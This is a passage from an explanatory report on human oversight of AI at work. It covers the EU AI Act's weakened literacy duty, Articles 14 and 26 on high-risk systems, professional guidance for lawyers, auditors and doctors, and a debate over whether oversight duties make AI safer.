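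According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that Parliament had already favoured a duty to take steps to improve literacy, in a negotiating position passed by 569 votes to 45. Employers should check the date of any advice they read. TechRadar's *What happens when AI is confidently wrong in the workplace?*, for example, still says that staff must have an appropriate level of literacy.

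Before the change, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* warned that only asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. That may still be true, but an authority can no longer insist that staff reach a sufficient level of AI literacy. A half-hour course like BCG's overview of GPT-4 would probably count as a measure, although the consultants who took it did no better than those who didn't on the case that GPT-4 got wrong.

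The change may matter less than it seems, because the old duty did not define "sufficient" by whether people could catch errors. The Lahore doctors had 20 hours of training, more than most employers are likely to offer, and planted errors still misled them. But an authority has less reason to ask whether training worked under the new wording than it did under the old.

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, enforce the AI literacy duty. They were due to start on 3 August 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Cabral (2025) argued that the Act contained no fine for neglecting AI literacy and that authorities could therefore only use other measures. The amended Act requires member states to set penalties for any infringement, which can include administrative fines, so an employer's risk now depends on national law.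 The EU's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for any infringement, but these are mainly companies that build both an AI model and the system based on it, or that run very large online platforms. It does not supervise ordinary firms that only use their products.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applications, and systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, such as some medical devices.

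Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits and notice when they malfunction. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Article 26 requires employers that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

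| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Design systems that people can oversee (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Assign competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |

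The Digital Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If the first unit of a product goes on sale before the relevant date, the duties apply to that product only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 that the oversight rules do not cover, provided the same design was already on sale in early 2028.

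The requirement about automation bias has the least evidence behind it. Teaching people about the bias did not help airline crews and only partly helped students. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that awareness is hard to enforce. An authority can establish that the manual contained a warning, but not that a radiologist had it in mind while working.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act makes providers responsible for awareness of the bias, although the bias depends partly on the setting in which people work. A provider can make a medication list easy to open, but it cannot stop a clinic from allowing its doctors only 30 seconds per draft.

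Other parts of the two articles fit the evidence better. People found more errors when they knew where a system tends to fail, so requiring overseers to understand its limits makes sense. Giving overseers authority helps with the double bind that Woods described. "Support" could include time to check, but Article 26 does not mention time and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. The Commission must write guidelines on applying the Act, and these must now cover Article 26. It could state in them that an overseer without enough time lacks the necessary support.

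Most of the work in which AI errors have caused public embarrassment falls outside these rules. The high-risk list does not include drafting a court filing for a client, writing a consultancy report or reviewing software code. For such work, the Act's main requirement for employers is the weakened duty to support AI literacy, and professional rules matter more.

### Guidance for lawyers, auditors and doctors

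The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear AI policies, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that staff follow them. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities discipline lawyers under rules that mostly follow the association's model.

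The Sullivan & Cromwell case shows that a firm can do much of what the opinion recommends and still fail. The opinion is more useful on fees, where it allows a lawyer who bills by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft for accuracy. Because the client pays for the check, the lawyer's cost (c in the checking inequality) falls, but a lawyer on a fixed fee still bears that cost.

The opinion also allows lawyers to check by sampling. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts may not have to read every contract if an earlier test on a smaller set found the summaries accurate. But if a test of 50 summaries finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or nearly 60 faulty summaries in 1,000. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the lawyer would need about 300 summaries without an error.

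Auditing standards require professional scepticism, but a UK review suggests that firms seldom find out how AI affects it. In June 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality, so they could not tell whether auditors using a given tool caught more misstatements or fewer.

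The firms could run such a test with their old audit files. They could mix files in which a misstatement was discovered later with sound ones, and give both to auditors working with and without the tool. The comparison would also show how often the tool leads auditors to pursue false alarms.

In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, recommended holding doctors responsible for how they respond to AI advice. It said doctors should be able to give a reason for following the advice and should document their reasons for departing from it. Thinking of a reason before accepting advice is a mild form of cognitive forcing. But if a hospital required written reasons only for rejecting advice, accepting it would be quicker, which would encourage over-reliance. For risky decisions, the hospital could instead ask for a one-line reason in either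 case.

### One list of measures compared with the trials

Employers who want more concrete guidance can use published lists of measures. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) offers 119 measures as options to discuss and adapt, as part of a training framework developed with EU funding. In the training, teams study a realistic case, identify its ethical problems and choose up to eight measures. The number is capped because participants tended to pick dozens.

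Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilot sessions with about 430 people, more than half of them in one group of engineering students. They used the sessions to improve the exercises and did not measure what participants learned. The measures themselves can be compared with the experiments on over-reliance.

| Measure | Closest evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Train users in what AI can and cannot do | BCG's overview did not help on the case GPT-4 got wrong, and the Lahore trial had no untrained group | Unproven |
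| Say when staff should question or verify output | Descriptions of where a system fails helped people find its errors | Some |
| Discourage staff from treating output as infallible | General warnings rarely improved discrimination | Weak |
| Design the interface to discourage hasty approval | Cognitive forcing made lay people accept fewer wrong suggestions | Some, at a cost in time and perhaps in right answers |
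| Show confidence scores | A traffic light and an accuracy figure raised doctors' scores, but confidence scores did not help in a laboratory experiment | Mixed |
| Train moderators regularly on representative examples | Students in Berlin who had met failures missed fewer of the same kind | Some, if the examples include errors and feedback |
| Make sure the system does not penalise users for rejecting its suggestions | No direct test | Untested |
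| Reassess how far people rely on the system | Airports track screeners' hit rates, without a comparison group | Untested as a remedy |

The last measure is worth including even though nobody has shown that it reduces errors, because an employer needs it to find out whether the others work. Eight of the 119 measures deal specifically with over-reliance and loss of skill. None of them mentions giving reviewers enough time, despite the evidence from software reviewers whose workload doubled.

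One of the framework's hypothetical cases shows why completing a checklist of measures is not enough. A group of hospitals uses AI to read chest X-rays. When the system is more than 95% confident that an image is normal, it drafts a report that the radiologist can accept with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40% of reports this way. For these images, the radiologist sees the draft and the confidence score but no explanation of what the system found.

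The hospitals already have one of the listed measures, since the system displays its confidence. But when every such draft scores above 95%, the score doesn't help the radiologist tell wrong drafts from right ones, and it may discourage a second look.

After the radiologist signs a report, the hospitals' system also compares it with its own reading and sends large differences for a second review. This cannot catch a missed tumour in a report that the radiologist accepted with one click, because that report is identical to the system's reading. The second review therefore checks cases where the radiologist disagreed with the system, but not those where the radiologist accepted its draft blindly. The hospitals would learn more by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the one-click reports without seeing the draft.

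### Whether a duty of oversight makes AI safer

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they had two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make it acceptable to adopt inadequate systems on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes, and they shift the blame for failures from agencies and suppliers to that person.

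Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and a hospital considers anything above 2% unsafe. The hospital buys it anyway because it assumes doctors will catch nine errors in ten, which would leave 1%. If doctors catch only four in ten, 6% of the decisions are wrong. Oversight prevents some errors, but patients may be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the system, which nobody would have approved without the promise of oversight.

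Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, makes a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

A human overseer can also make decisions worse. Employers will need someone to oversee any system that screens job applications, but in Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than that AI would have been alone. It might be better for the overseer to look for patterns, such as the system rejecting older applicants, than to decide every application again. But EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people, which limits how far an employer can leave individual applications to the system.

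The main reply to Green is that a legal duty can make employers fund what oversight needs to work. Suppose a team has to review 1,000 AI outputs a week and a proper check takes three minutes. The checks would take 50 hours, which is more than one full-time job. If the law required only that a person approve each output, the employer could assign them all to somebody with ten hours to spare, who would have 36 seconds for each. A duty to provide training, authority and support gives the head of the team an argument for an extra post, which good intentions alone do not. It also protects careful employers from competitors who save money by skipping the checks. The AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers' rights more strongly, so a union might be able to negotiate a guaranteed minimum time for checks.

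This reply holds only if someone enforces the parts of the duty that cost money. An inspector can confirm in an hour that a company has a policy, a training record and a named overseer, but a company can have all three while its reviewers approve everything. In that case, the rules would have the effect Green describes.

Green still wants machines to be supervised. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his alternative as "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and evaluate it, then win approval through a democratic review. Green wants the justification to include evidence that people can really oversee the system. In the hospital example, the purchase would have depended on a trial of how many errors the doctors catch, and the figure of four in ten would have stopped it.

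The two sides therefore disagree more about who has to prove that human checking of AI works, and when, than about whether people should check it. Green's approach requires the organisation to prove this before it starts using the AI, which is expensive for a small clinic and slow for everyone. It suits public bodies better than private firms, which have no democratic process to approve their software. A supplier could test its system once with typical users and share the results, but those users might have more time than the clinic's doctors.

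A duty to measure oversight can also become a formality. An employer that sets its own test can plant obvious errors and report that its reviewers caught 95% of them. Regulators could make this harder by supplying the test cases, changing them regularly, and requiring employers to report how many correct outputs their reviewers rejected in the same test.
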